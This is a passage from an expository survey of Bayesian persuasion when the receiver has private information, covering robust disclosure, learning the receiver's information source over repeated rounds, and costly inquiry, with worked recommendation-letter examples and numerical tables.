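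When *q* is above 0.707, the professor writes two kinds of letter, glowing and lukewarm. A glowing letter brings the employer's belief to *q*, and she hires the candidate whether or not the candidate passed. A lukewarm letter brings her belief to 1 − *q*, and she hires only if the candidate passed. Since the two beliefs must average to 1/3, the professor writes glowing letters for a share (*q* − 2/3)/(2*q* − 1) of the candidates. The employer's payoff is *q* − 2/3.

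At *q* = 0.8, in a pool of 900 candidates, the professor writes glowing letters for 160 strong candidates and 40 weak ones, and lukewarm letters for the other 140 strong and 560 weak ones. The employer hires all 200 candidates with glowing letters and the 224 with lukewarm letters who passed, 112 strong and 112 weak. That makes 424 hires, or 0.471 per candidate.

| Accuracy of the test, *q* | Professor's payoff, known test | Professor's payoff, private test | Employer's payoff, known test | Employer's payoff, private test | Strong candidates hired, private test |
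|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0 | 0.111 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.633 | 0.476 | 0.033 | 0.190 | 100% |
| 0.75 | 0.583 | 0.479 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 84% |
| 0.8 | 0.533 | 0.471 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 0.433 | 0.419 | 0.233 | 0.233 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 100% |

When the test is weak, keeping its result secret from the professor protects the employer more than the test does. At *q* = 0.6, the test is worth nothing to her if there are no letters or if the professor sees the result. If the result is private, the professor has to write every letter as if the candidate had failed. Out of 300 candidates, he praises 67 weak ones instead of 100, and the employer's payoff rises from 0 to 0.111.

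This protection ends abruptly at the switch, where the employer's payoff drops from about 0.195 to 0.040 as *q* passes 0.707. The professor is indifferent between the two policies at that point, and the number of hires stays at about 141 out of 300. But 23 strong candidates who have lukewarm letters and wrongly failed the test lose their places to 23 weak ones. The employer's payoff doesn't return to its level just before the switch until the test's accuracy reaches about 0.86.

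Above the switch, secrecy hurts the professor without helping the employer. At *q* = 0.8, the employer hires 300 strong and 180 weak candidates out of 900 if the professor sees the results, and 272 strong and 152 weak if not. She hires 28 fewer of each, so her payoff is the same. Hiring someone who failed but has a glowing letter is worth exactly zero to her, and so is hiring someone who passed but has a lukewarm letter. She can therefore always ignore the letters and hire exactly those who pass, which gives her the same payoff of *q* − 2/3.

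The professor's payoff also rises just after the switch, from 0.471 to 0.479 at *q* = 0.75. The rise is much smaller than in Kolotilin's example because the candidate pool is better. Kolotilin's school has a range in which it gives only Bs and Cs, but only if fewer than about 29 percent of the candidates are good. In the letter example, one third are strong, so a good test result is already enough for a hire before the professor switches, and that range does not occur.

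### Why the imitation argument fails

The professor never gains from a more accurate known test, because the professor could have imitated it. For the same reason, the professor is never better off when the employer has a private test than when the employer has no test.

The argument fails when one private test replaces another. Suppose the employer has a test with accuracy 0.71 and the professor wants to give her the same information as a test with accuracy 0.8. The professor would have to correct some of the wrong results and leave the right ones alone, which requires knowing each result. Adding an independent second test would not work either, because she would learn more from two results that agree than from two that disagree, while a single test of accuracy 0.8 produces only two levels of belief. So the professor's payoff at *q* = 0.75 can be higher than at 0.71, although both payoffs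 are below the 0.667 available with no test.

### Asking the employer what she saw

The professor could try to recover the lost payoff by asking for the test result before writing the letter, but the employer has no reason to answer truthfully. At *q* = 0.6, the professor's best rule for known results was to praise three quarters of the weak candidates who passed but only one third of those who failed. Out of 300 candidates, 60 strong and 80 weak ones pass. If the employer reports these passes truthfully, the professor praises 60 strong and 60 weak candidates, which is worth nothing to the employer. If the employer claims that they failed, the professor praises the same 60 strong candidates but only about 27 weak ones, which is worth about 33 to the employer. The employer therefore always claims that the candidate failed. The professor then praises all the strong candidates and one third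 of the weak ones, which is the best scheme for a private test.

With only two states and two actions, asking the employer about her test result gains the professor nothing over sending one kind of letter to everyone, even if the questions reward her for admitting to a pass. Suppose the professor offers two rules and the employer chooses one according to her test result. Each rule gives a probability of recommending a strong candidate and a probability of recommending a weak one. If one rule recommended more of the strong and fewer of the weak, she would always choose it. So the rule she chooses after a pass must recommend more of both. The professor can then combine the two rules into a single letter with three grades. A candidate gets the top grade if both rules would recommend hiring, the middle grade if only the more generous rule would, and the bottom grade otherwise. After a fail, the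 employer hires only candidates with the top grade, and after a pass she also hires those with the middle grade.

*Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2016) proves this equivalence for two states and two actions. It also notes that the equivalence extends to private information correlated with the state, as long as the employer's payoff, weighted by how likely each type is in each state, still ranks the types in a single order. The letter example meets this condition.

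### When the private information is about tastes

Most of Kolotilin and colleagues' paper deals with a receiver whose private information concerns her own preferences and is unrelated to the state. A candidate's ability ω can take any value between 0 and 1, and hiring costs the employer *r*, which only she knows. Her payoff from hiring is ω − *r*, so she hires if the expected ability is at least *r*. The school can publish one report for all employers, or it can ask each employer for her cost and tailor the report to her answer.

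Kolotilin and colleagues show that tailoring gains the school nothing if the employer has only two actions, both parties' payoffs are linear in ability, and the employer's cost is independent of ability. Their proof plots the employer's payoff against her cost. As her cost rises, her payoff falls at a rate equal to the probability that she hires. An employer with a high cost hires no more often than one with a low cost, so the curve never gets steeper as cost rises, which makes it convex. The curve also lies between what she would get with no information and what she would get if she saw the ability herself. They prove that a single public report can produce any convex curve between these bounds. The curve determines how often each type of employer hires. The school's payoff in their model depends only on that and on the employers' payoffs, so a public report that produces the same curve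 as a tailored scheme does just as well for the school.

They also find the best report for a large class of cost distributions. If the logarithm of the density of costs is concave, as it is for the normal distribution, the school should disclose the exact ability of candidates below some threshold and say only "above the threshold" for everyone else. Suppose ability is uniform and the density of costs is 6*r*(1 − *r*), which peaks in the middle. By their formulas, the threshold is then 1/4, and a candidate above it has an expected ability of 5/8. On average, a candidate is hired with probability 0.526, compared with 0.5 if the school discloses everything or nothing.

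Kolotilin and colleagues apply the result to a government that can close media outlets. Each outlet praises the government if the state of affairs exceeds the outlet's standard and criticises it otherwise. The government cannot see how each citizen feels about it. It does best to close every outlet whose standard is above some level and leave the rest open. It would gain nothing from a more elaborate policy, such as making each citizen choose a single outlet.

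A receiver who knows her own tastes better can also end up worse off. If the sender cares only about whether she acts, its payoff at each expected state is the probability that her cost lies below that state. Kolotilin shows that the sender reveals everything if this payoff function is convex over the relevant range and nothing if it is concave. When the function is only slightly convex, it can become slightly concave if the receiver learns a little more about her cost. She then loses all the information the sender used to give her and gains almost nothing from knowing her cost better. Kolotilin thinks this sensitivity may help explain why similar-looking schools disclose very different amounts on their transcripts.

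It would be useful to know in general whether a change in the receiver's private information makes the sender reveal more or less. *The comparative statics of persuasion* (Curello and Sinander, 2022) identifies the changes in the sender's payoff function that lead the sender to reveal more, assuming the payoff depends only on the expected state. Roughly, the function must become more convex. With more than two states, however, the original function's shape must also meet a restrictive condition, or whether the sender reveals more can depend on the prior.

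### When the private information is about the state

A private observation of the state changes the shape of the sender's best scheme, because the observation itself sorts good from bad after the message has arrived. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, study this case. The receiver accepts or rejects a project, her payoff from accepting rises with its quality, and the sender always wants her to accept. Before she hears from the sender, she has some evidence of her own, which is more likely to be favourable the higher the quality is. (Technically, the relative likelihood of a more favourable observation compared with a less favourable one must rise with quality.)

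In their example, an online platform wants a customer to buy a product whose quality *s* is uniform between 0 and 1. Buying is worth *s* − 3/4 to her. If she has no information of her own, the platform does best to reveal only whether the quality is above 1/2. She buys if it is, since the average quality is then exactly 3/4. Now suppose she privately gets good news with probability *s* and bad news otherwise. The platform then does best to divide the products into three groups. It recommends those of middling quality strongly enough that she buys even after bad news. It gives a vaguer message about the best products and some of the worse ones, and she buys these only after good news. She never buys the rest.

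In a numerical solution of Guo and Shmaya's conditions for this example, the platform sends the firm recommendation for qualities between about 0.66 and 0.88, and the vaguer message for qualities between about 0.45 and 0.66 or above about 0.88. It makes a sale with probability 0.45. This probability would be 0.50 if the customer had no news of her own and 0.48 if the platform could see her news. If the platform insisted on convincing her even after bad news, it would sell only products with quality above 5/8, with probability 0.375.

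The platform puts its best products in the same group as mediocre ones because the customer's own news affects how likely she thinks very high quality is. A customer with bad news thinks it unlikely, so leaving the best products out of the firm recommendation barely weakens it for her. A customer with good news thinks it quite likely, so including the best products in the vaguer group makes her willing to accept the mediocre ones too. The customer will also get good news about most of the best products. Guo and Shmaya cite research by Mayzlin and Shin on a similar pattern in advertising, where ads for both the best and the worst products tend to omit specific details, while those for middling products include them.

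Guo and Shmaya prove that, in general, the qualities any one receiver accepts form a single unbroken range, and that a more optimistic receiver accepts everything a less optimistic one would, and possibly some better and worse projects too. This differs from the taste case above, in which the school discloses low abilities and pools all the high ones. Guo and Shmaya also show that the switch in the letter example reappears in a version of the platform example with adjustable accuracy. The platform should convince both types together when the receiver's news is inaccurate and treat them differently once its accuracy passes a threshold.

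Asking the customer for her news does not help the platform here either. Under Guo and Shmaya's assumptions, the sender's best public scheme does at least as well as any tailored one. This result is weaker than in the taste case, where a public report could reproduce every outcome of a tailored scheme. Guo and Shmaya give an example of a tailored scheme whose outcome no public scheme can reproduce. A project has a quality of −1000, 1 or 10, which is also the receiver's payoff from accepting it. The sender recommends acceptance to an optimistic receiver only at 10 and to a pessimistic one only at 1. Each receiver is willing to report her type truthfully and follow her recommendation. If both recommendations were public, both receivers would accept at 1 and at 10. The sender has no reason to choose this tailored scheme, though, since it prefers more acceptances.

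### More than two actions

These results on asking depend heavily on the receiver having a yes-or-no choice. Suppose an employer can reject a candidate, offer a trial period or make a permanent hire, and the school cares only about permanent hires. Two employers have different standards for each step. Kolotilin and colleagues construct an example of this kind in which the sender does better with tailored reports than with any public one. In hiring terms, the school offers the less demanding employer extra detail about which weaker candidates deserve a trial, and in return she accepts a slightly lower standard for permanent hires. The more demanding employer would give none of those candidates a trial, so the extra detail has no value to her and she is willing to take a different report. A public report would give each employer the other's information too, so the less demanding one could get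 her detail without accepting the lower standard. Kolotilin and colleagues also show that tailoring can help with only two actions if the receiver's payoff is not linear in the state.

Candogan and Strack (2023), in *Optimal disclosure of information to privately informed agents*, measure how much a sender can lose by not asking the receiver about her private information. They allow any number of actions, but assume that payoffs are linear in the state and that the receiver's private information concerns her tastes or costs and is independent of the state. In the worst case, with n possible receiver types, the best public scheme earns the sender 1/n of what it could get by asking, or a tenth with ten types. They show that no better guarantee holds across all such problems.

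Candogan and Strack also show that the best tailored scheme needs no randomness when the state varies continuously. For each reported type, the sender divides the states into groups and recommends one action for each group. A group may consist of several separate pieces, but the shortest intervals covering any two groups are either disjoint or nested. The platform's groups in Guo and Shmaya's example also have this shape, since the interval from 0.66 to 0.88 lies inside the one from 0.45 to 1. For a single receiver, the number of these intervals that need to overlap at any point is at most the number of types plus two. The sender therefore has to choose only the endpoints of the intervals, and with finitely many actions Candogan and Strack turn this choice into a convex optimization problem that a computer can solve.

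In Guo and Shmaya's two-action model, a more optimistic receiver accepts whenever a less optimistic one does. This simple ranking does not carry over to models with more actions. Candogan and Strack find optimal schemes there in which, for some states, both the lowest and the highest type take a higher action than the types between them.

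## Can the sender guard against, or learn, what the receiver knows?

The professor in the previous example could not see the employer's test results but knew how accurate the test was. Many senders don't know even that. The employer may have a contact at the university, or she may have no outside information. A scheme that is best when she has one source of information can fail badly when she has another.

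With the coin-toss letters, an employer who has no source of her own hires 100 strong and 100 weak candidates out of 300. Suppose a contact vouches for one in every hundred strong candidates and says nothing about anyone else. The employer hires the one candidate the contact vouches for and rejects the other praised candidates, because 99 are strong and 100 are weak. Hires fall from 200 to 1. If the professor had known about the contact and praised 99 weak candidates instead of 100, the employer would have hired 199 candidates.

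The professor can cautiously write letters that do tolerably well whatever the employer's source of information is. Alternatively, the professor can deal with the employer repeatedly and infer the employer's source from whom she hires.

### Planning for the worst source

Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, study a sender that has a guess about the receiver's outside information but does not fully trust it. The sender first finds the schemes that do best against an imagined opponent, who sees each message and then gives the receiver whatever further information hurts the sender most. From these schemes, it picks the one with the highest payoff if its guess is right. Dworczak and Pavan call this scheme a robust solution.

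The opponent can always reveal the state, so no scheme can guarantee the sender more than the sender would get from full disclosure. The sender can secure that amount by disclosing everything itself. The professor can therefore guarantee at most 100 hires out of 300.

Only honest letters achieve it. Suppose the professor praises all the strong candidates and *n* of the weak ones, where *n* is at most 100. The opponent can vouch for just over 100 − *n* of the strong candidates. The other praised candidates then include slightly more weak ones than strong ones, so the employer rejects them all. Each undeserved letter therefore gains the professor one hire if the employer has no source and loses one in the worst case.

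With more than two states, a cautious sender can often withhold some information. In Dworczak and Pavan's main example, a defendant is innocent with probability 1/2, guilty of a misdemeanour with probability 1/4 and guilty of a felony with probability 1/4. The judge convicts if she thinks the probability of guilt is at least 2/3. If she convicts, she gives the maximum sentence when she thinks a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants the longest possible sentence on average. Suppose sentences range from 2 to 10 years. A prosecutor who is sure that the judge will hear from no one else labels all guilty defendants and half of the innocent ones "guilty", which gives an average of 7.5 years. Full disclosure gives an average of 3 years.

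The robust solution is for the prosecutor to clear every innocent defendant but not say which crime a guilty one committed. If no witness appears, the average sentence is 5 years. If a hostile witness appears, the worst she can do is reveal the crime. That lowers the average to 3 years, the same as under full disclosure, so staying silent about the crime does not reduce the worst-case average.

### Which states the sender must separate

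Under Dworczak and Pavan's separation theorem, a message may leave the receiver unsure which of several states is true only if revealing the state to her would not make the sender better off on average. This must hold for every belief she could have about those states. If it fails for even one belief, the whole group of states is ruled out, because the opponent can sometimes bring her to that belief and otherwise reveal the state. The condition depends only on which states the message leaves possible, not on how likely it makes each one.

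The prosecutor cannot leave the judge unsure whether a defendant is innocent or a felon, because a judge who thinks he is probably innocent acquits, while revealing which he is would sometimes lead to a conviction. The prosecutor can leave her unsure which of the two crimes a defendant committed, because whatever odds she gives them, her sentence is at least as long as the one she would give on average if she knew the crime.

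The same test can require partial disclosure. In another of Dworczak and Pavan's examples, a seller values an item at some amount that only the seller will learn, and the buyer values it at a fixed amount *D* more. They trade if both accept a randomly drawn price. The seller must separate values more than *D* apart, since a buyer who suspects the lower value will refuse every price that a seller with the higher value would accept. The seller can safely pool values closer than that, and benefits from doing so.

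Dworczak and Pavan also apply the theorem to Guo and Shmaya's informed buyer. If the seller has a guess about the buyer's private news but does not trust it, then under every robust solution the buyer learns whether the product is worth its price. In the earlier platform example, the platform would then sell only the quarter of its products with quality above 3/4, compared with 45 percent when it knows how accurate the customer's news is.

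A cautious sender must reveal more when there are several receivers who may hear different things. Suppose two judges must both vote to convict, and the shorter of their proposed sentences applies. A hostile source could tell one judge exactly which crime the defendant committed and give the other a hint that is right two times in three. A felon then gets 10 years only if the hint is right, and about 7.3 if it is wrong. The average sentence for the guilty falls below the 6 years that full disclosure would give, so the cautious prosecutor must also reveal which crime was committed. If the judges have to share everything they learn, the prosecutor can again withhold this information.

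### Does caution make the sender more truthful?

Caution makes the professor completely honest, but the general result is weaker. Dworczak and Pavan prove that for any scheme that is best under the sender's guess, some robust solution is either more informative in Blackwell's sense or cannot be ranked against it. So caution never forces the sender to reveal strictly less, but it may lead the sender to reveal different things.

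In some problems, guarding against the worst case doesn't restrict the sender's choice of scheme. Dworczak and Pavan give the example of an adviser who tells a monopolist about a buyer's willingness to pay and wants to maximise the buyer's surplus. A monopolist who knows what the buyer would pay charges exactly that, so full disclosure leaves the buyer with no surplus, and information from outside sources can't make the buyer worse off than that. The adviser can therefore use the scheme that is best under its guess about what the monopolist knows, even if that scheme conceals a lot.

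The result also depends on the opponent being able to react to the message. If the receiver consulted her source beforehand, what she learned cannot depend on the message. Dworczak and Pavan show in a supplement that the scheme that is best under the sender's guess can then be strictly more informative than every robust scheme. For the professor, the order makes no difference, because a prior source might leave the employer almost certain that a strong candidate is weak, and then only proof will get that candidate hired.

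One objection is that a sender that puts the worst case first is guarding against a hostile source that may not exist. Dworczak and Pavan consider a sender that maximises a weighted average of its payoff in the worst case and its payoff if its guess is right. Under a mild condition, this sender chooses a robust solution once the weight on the worst case is high enough. In the letter example, the threshold is 1/2, because an undeserved letter gains the professor as much when there is no source as it loses when the source is hostile. A professor who thinks a hostile source is less likely than no source will therefore keep tossing the coin.

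### When the sender knows a little about the source

Most senders can at least rule out some sources. In *Robust Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver* (2018, journal version 2021), Hu and Weng assume that the sender knows the range in which the receiver's belief will lie after she consults her source. The source does not react to the sender's message. The sender judges each scheme by its lowest expected payoff over all sources that keep the receiver's belief in that range.

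Hu and Weng find a scheme's worst-case payoff by plotting the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's private belief, then taking the highest convex function that lies on or below the plot over the permitted range. The worst-case payoff is the height of this function at the prior. This mirrors the concave closure, except that the opponent splits the receiver's beliefs to hurt the sender.

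If every source is possible, full disclosure is optimal. Hu and Weng solve an example, with the same hiring threshold as the letters example, in which the receiver's private belief cannot fall below some floor α. The sender should use the scheme that would be best if the prior were α. With Lin and colleagues' payoffs, the professor praises every strong candidate and each weak one with probability α/(1 − α). The employer then hires everyone the professor praises, whatever she learns from her source, so the professor's payoff is 1/3 + (2/3) · α/(1 − α) for every source that keeps her private belief at or above α.

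A failed test of accuracy 0.6 leaves the employer with a belief of 1/4. A professor who knows only that no source can push the employer's belief below 1/4 gets 0.556, the same as one who knows the test. With a more accurate test, a professor who knows only the lower bound does worse than one who knows the test. A fail at accuracy 0.8 leaves a belief of 1/9, and the professor gets 0.417 from knowing this bound, compared with 0.471 from knowing the test. The employer gains more than the professor loses, since the employer's payoff is 0.250 instead of 0.133.

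Hu and Weng also show that as the range shrinks towards the prior, the sender's guaranteed payoff approaches what it would get from a receiver with no source. This holds if every action the receiver might choose is uniquely best at some belief. The sender has to adjust its scheme slightly to get this payoff, as the professor did by praising 99 weak candidates instead of 100. In *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026) find that typical persuasion problems are similarly robust to a little uncertainty about what the receiver wants.

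The receiver's past behaviour can help the sender narrow down what the receiver's prior might be. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) identifies the priors consistent with the receiver's observed choices, then finds the best scheme given that any of them may be correct, for models with two actions or two states. A sender that meets the receiver often enough can also learn by experimenting.

### Learning the source from the receiver's actions

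Vurankaya and Topcu study a repeated game in which the receiver's private signals come from a source that is unknown to the sender and stays the same in every round. In each round, the sender announces a signalling scheme, then sees the state and sends a message. The receiver combines the message with her private signal and chooses one of two actions. The sender observes nothing about her except that action.

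The letter example shows how this can be enough. Suppose the employer's test has accuracy 0.8 and the professor doesn't know this. As in the earlier private-test example, the employer hires a candidate who passed if the letter alone would bring her belief to at least 0.2, and one who failed if it would bring it to at least 0.8.

The professor can find the two beliefs at which her candidates' hiring rate jumps by trying letters that produce different beliefs. At 0.2, the rate jumps by 0.8 among strong candidates and by 0.2 among weak ones, which are their probabilities of passing. The jumps at 0.8 give their probabilities of failing. To test the belief 0.2, the professor can send the same letter about every weak candidate and half of the strong ones, and record the hires separately for each kind. She can do this only because she knows who is strong.

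With more than two states, a single number can't describe a belief, so each private signal has a boundary in the space of beliefs instead of a threshold. The boundary is a hyperplane, which is a line if there are three states and a plane if there are four. It separates the beliefs at which the receiver takes the first action after that signal from those at which she takes the second. The hyperplanes divide the space into regions, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of states.

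Vurankaya and Topcu's algorithm avoids exploring every region. It picks a random belief over the states in which the first action is right and another over the states in which the second is right, then searches along the line between them. From the first belief to the second, the frequency of the first action in each state can only fall, and it falls in steps. The algorithm finds these steps by repeatedly halving the interval that contains them. Because the endpoints are random, each step very likely marks a crossing with only one hyperplane, and its size in each state is then the probability of the corresponding signal in that state.

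The algorithm then tests beliefs near each crossing to find the angle of the hyperplane. In principle the signal's probabilities already determine the angle, but small errors in them could put a belief on the wrong side of the hyperplane. Signals that are very rare or almost conclusive are impractical to measure one by one, so the algorithm may miss some of them, which lowers the payoff slightly.

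After this exploration, the sender computes a scheme and uses it for all the remaining rounds. The scheme keeps almost all of the receiver's beliefs a small distance away from the estimated boundaries. The sender needs this margin because a small error can change an indifferent receiver's action, which is also why the coin toss was fragile.

### How fast the sender learns

Vurankaya and Topcu use regret to measure how much payoff the sender loses while learning. Regret after *T* rounds is *V*\* · *T* minus the learning sender's expected total payoff, where *V*\* is the best expected payoff per round for a sender that knows the source. They prove that regret grows no faster than *T*^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Average regret per round therefore goes to zero, but halving the bound on it takes about 16 times as many rounds.

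The exponent 3/4 comes from a trade-off between exploring for longer and losing more in each later round. Reducing the error to ε takes a number of exploratory rounds proportional to 1/ε³, and in each later round the sender loses an amount proportional to ε. The total, 1/ε³ + ε*T*, is smallest when ε is about *T*^(−1/4), which makes both terms about *T*^(3/4). Vurankaya and Topcu don't know whether another algorithm could improve on this rate.

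The bound is weak for realistic numbers of rounds. For about the first 1.2 million letters, it is no better than assuming that the professor loses everything in every round (using the parameter formulas in the paper's appendix and a test of accuracy 0.8). The professor can learn much faster in such a simple case. If the professor knows that the test is equally accurate for strong and weak candidates, the coin-toss letters are enough to learn its accuracy, because the employer hires exactly those praised candidates who pass. After 500 letters praising strong candidates, the professor's estimate of the accuracy would typically be off by about two percentage points.

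The result also requires the sender to know the prior, both parties' payoffs and the number of signals the source can produce. The source must stay fixed, and the receiver must have only two actions. Computing the final scheme takes time exponential in the product of the number of states and the number of signals. The computation is trivial for two states and two signals, but with ten of each there are about 2^100 cases. Whether a fast method exists for receivers with two actions is an open question.

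### Receivers of unknown type

Earlier work on learning to persuade mostly studied a sender that does not know the receiver's payoffs. In Castiglioni and colleagues' *Online Bayesian persuasion* (2020), an adversary chooses the receiver's type in each round from a finite list. Vurankaya and Topcu point out that the sender knows the payoffs of every type on the list and remains the receiver's only source of information. The sender can still bring its average regret toward zero, but the algorithms for doing so take exponential time.

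The difficulty is computational and does not come from the adversary. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, explain that under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can get within any constant factor of the best single scheme, even if the sender knows how likely each type is. They show that if the sender can instead offer a menu of schemes and ask the receiver for her type before the state is drawn, the sender can find the best menu with a linear program of manageable size.

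A 2026 paper by Bollini and colleagues studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower of unknown type responds. According to Vurankaya and Topcu, it shows that a leader who sees only the follower's actions generally cannot bring average regret to zero. The result does not apply to the sender in Vurankaya and Topcu's own model because that sender also sees the state, which is correlated with the receiver's private signal.

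### How much protection survives repetition

The table shows what the professor and the employer get in the letter example as the professor learns more about the employer's test. In the first row, the professor plans for the worst possible source. In the third, the professor has learned the test's accuracy from the employer's hiring decisions.

| What the professor knows | Professor, accuracy 0.6 | Employer, accuracy 0.6 | Professor, accuracy 0.8 | Employer, accuracy 0.8 |
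|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| The lowest belief it can leave her with | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.417 | 0.250 |
| The accuracy of the test | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0.471 | 0.133 |
| Each result | 0.667 | 0 | 0.533 | 0.133 |

With repetition, the professor can eventually do as well as in the third row, but no better. She gradually learns how accurate the employer's test is, so the employer loses the protection that came from the professor not knowing this. Against a cautious professor, that was most of the employer's protection. The professor still doesn't see the individual results, which still protects the employer at an accuracy of 0.6 but not at 0.8.

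The receiver might earn a higher payoff if she planned ahead. Vurankaya and Topcu's receiver always takes the action that is best for her in the current round. That is reasonable if the receivers are different customers, but less so if one employer deals with the same professor for years. With a test of accuracy 0.6, the employer could reject candidates who failed unless the letter alone brought her belief to 0.7, although 0.6 would be enough to justify hiring them. If the professor took 0.7 for her true standard and wrote letters to meet it, the employer's payoff would rise from 0.111 to 0.190.

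## Does a receiver who can investigate for herself end up better informed?

In every example so far, the employer's own information was free, and she used it whatever the letter said. But she may pay for a skills test only if the letter leaves her in doubt, or she may not bother to read the letter. The letter can then affect how much she investigates as well as whom she hires. A professor who expects her to investigate may also write a different letter, so being able to investigate doesn't guarantee that she knows more when she decides.

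### A test the employer can buy

*Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition* (Matysková and Montes, 2021) studies a receiver who hears from the sender first and can then pay to learn more. Suppose that after reading a letter, the employer can pay *c* for a test that shows for certain whether the candidate is strong. The figures below apply the paper's method to the letter example.

Let *m* be her belief, after the letter, that the candidate is strong. Without the test she gets the larger of 0 (from rejecting) and 2*m* − 1 (from hiring). With the test she hires only if the candidate is strong, which gives her *m* − *c*. Before its cost, the test is therefore worth *m* − max(0, 2*m* − 1), which equals min(*m*, 1 − *m*). She buys it when this exceeds *c*. If *c* is below 1/2, she rejects candidates without testing when *m* is below *c*, tests them when *m* is between *c* and 1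 − *c*, and hires them without testing when *m* is above 1 − *c*.

The coin-toss letters now fail because they leave the receiver at *m* = 1/2, where the test is worth most to her, so she tests all 200 praised candidates and hires only the 100 strong ones. The professor does better by making praise reliable enough that the receiver hires without testing. The professor's payoff is 0 when *m* is below *c*, *m* when it is in the testing range between *c* and 1 − *c* (because tested candidates get the job only if they are strong), and 1 from 1 − *c* upwards. The concave closure of this payoff is min(*m*/(1 − *c*), 1), which equals 1/(3(1 − *c*)) at the prior. The professor achieves this value by praising every strong candidate and each weak one with probability *c*/(2(1 − *c*)).

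At *c* = 0.2, the professor praises 100 strong and 25 weak candidates out of 300. The employer then believes a praised candidate is strong with probability 0.8. At that belief, the benefit of testing equals its cost, so under the tie-breaking rule she hires all 125 without testing them.

| Cost of the test, *c* | Belief that praise must produce | Weak candidates praised, out of 200 | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff, letters and test | Employer's payoff, test only |
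|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 11 | 0.370 | 0.296 | 0.233 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.133 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 43 | 0.476 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 67 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |

The option to buy the test protects the employer even though she never uses it, and even when she would not buy the test without the letters. At *c* = 0.4, testing an unknown candidate costs more than the 1/3 it is worth. But the test is worth more to her once a candidate has been praised, so the professor still has to cut undeserved praise from 100 candidates to 67.

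The receiver can also end up less well informed but better off. At *c* = 0.2 and with no letters, she would test everyone and make no mistakes, and her payoff after the cost of the tests would be 0.133. With letters, she hires 25 weak candidates but saves the cost of 300 tests, and her payoff is 0.250.

### Why the sender prevents further inquiry

In Matysková and Montes's general model, the receiver can acquire any information about the state, in any amount. Her cost is λ times the expected fall in her uncertainty. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ γ(ω) ln γ(ω), where γ(ω) is the probability she assigns to state ω. Entropy is 0 when she is certain and highest when she considers all states equally likely.

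Matysková and Montes prove that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver does not investigate. Suppose a message would leave her wanting to investigate. The sender can predict which investigation she would choose, carry it out at no cost, and send her the result. She then reaches the same final beliefs and takes the same actions, but saves the cost of investigating. She has no reason to investigate further, because her original investigation would already have included anything more that was worth its cost to learn.

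The sender therefore faces the usual persuasion problem with one added constraint: every message must leave the receiver with a belief at which she chooses not to investigate further. As λ falls and inquiry becomes less costly, fewer beliefs satisfy this constraint, so the change can never help the sender. With the payoffs from the letter example, praise must raise the employer's belief to at least e^(1/λ)/(1 + e^(1/λ)), which is 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.88 at λ = 1/2.

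This argument assumes that the receiver can buy exactly as much information as she wants. Matysková and Montes show that it can fail when she can buy only one noisy test at a fixed fee. Suppose the test has accuracy 0.8 and one third of the candidates are strong. By their formulas, if the fee is below about 0.064, the professor writes lukewarm letters about some candidates so that the receiver will test them, and she hires those who pass. Her payoff is 0.133 minus the fee, so it falls to 0.070 as the fee approaches 0.064. At a higher fee, such as 0.07, the professor switches to praise that is convincing enough to make the test unnecessary. The receiver's payoff then jumps to 0.21, which is more than the 0.133 she would get if the test were free.

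### When cheaper inquiry hurts the receiver

Matysková and Montes prove that, with flexible inquiry, two states and two actions, a lower cost of inquiry never hurts the receiver. They assume that the sender gains from persuasion at every cost level and is not indifferent in certain ways. The professor keeps the employer from testing by making her more certain, which also helps her choose well. When the receiver has more than two actions, the sender may have to make her less certain to prevent inquiry.

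In their example, the state is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver chooses an action from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. She wants the action to be close to twice the state, while the sender wants it close to the state itself. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the action and the value that player prefers. They agree on the direction of the action but disagree about its size. If the receiver knew the state, she would choose −2 or 2, while the sender would rather she chose −1 or 1.

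When the minister cannot inquire, the adviser sends a message that is right seven times in eight, the most accurate message after which she will still take the mild action. If she can inquire, she would respond to this message by checking further and, once sure enough, taking the extreme action. A more accurate message would lead her to take the extreme action directly. So the adviser sends a less accurate message, which leaves the minister so unsure that the inquiry she would need is not worthwhile.

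Matysková and Montes's formulas imply that the message is right 84 percent of the time at λ = 15 and 79 percent at λ = 6. The minister's payoff is −2 when she cannot inquire, −2.25 at λ = 15 and −2.67 at λ = 6. She never inquires in equilibrium, so everything she learns comes from the adviser, and she knows less when the adviser tells her less. Just below λ = 6, inquiry becomes so easy that the adviser cannot keep her from the extreme actions. The adviser then reveals the state, and the minister's payoff rises to 0. If the minister is the cautious one, the adviser reveals everything at every value of λ.

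### When the message itself takes effort to read

Some receivers have no source of information besides the sender, and absorbing the sender's message takes effort. UCLA's *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience* gives the example of an online retailer whose customers scan only part of the recommendations and reviews on a page. What the retailer displays affects what customers look at, and therefore what they buy.

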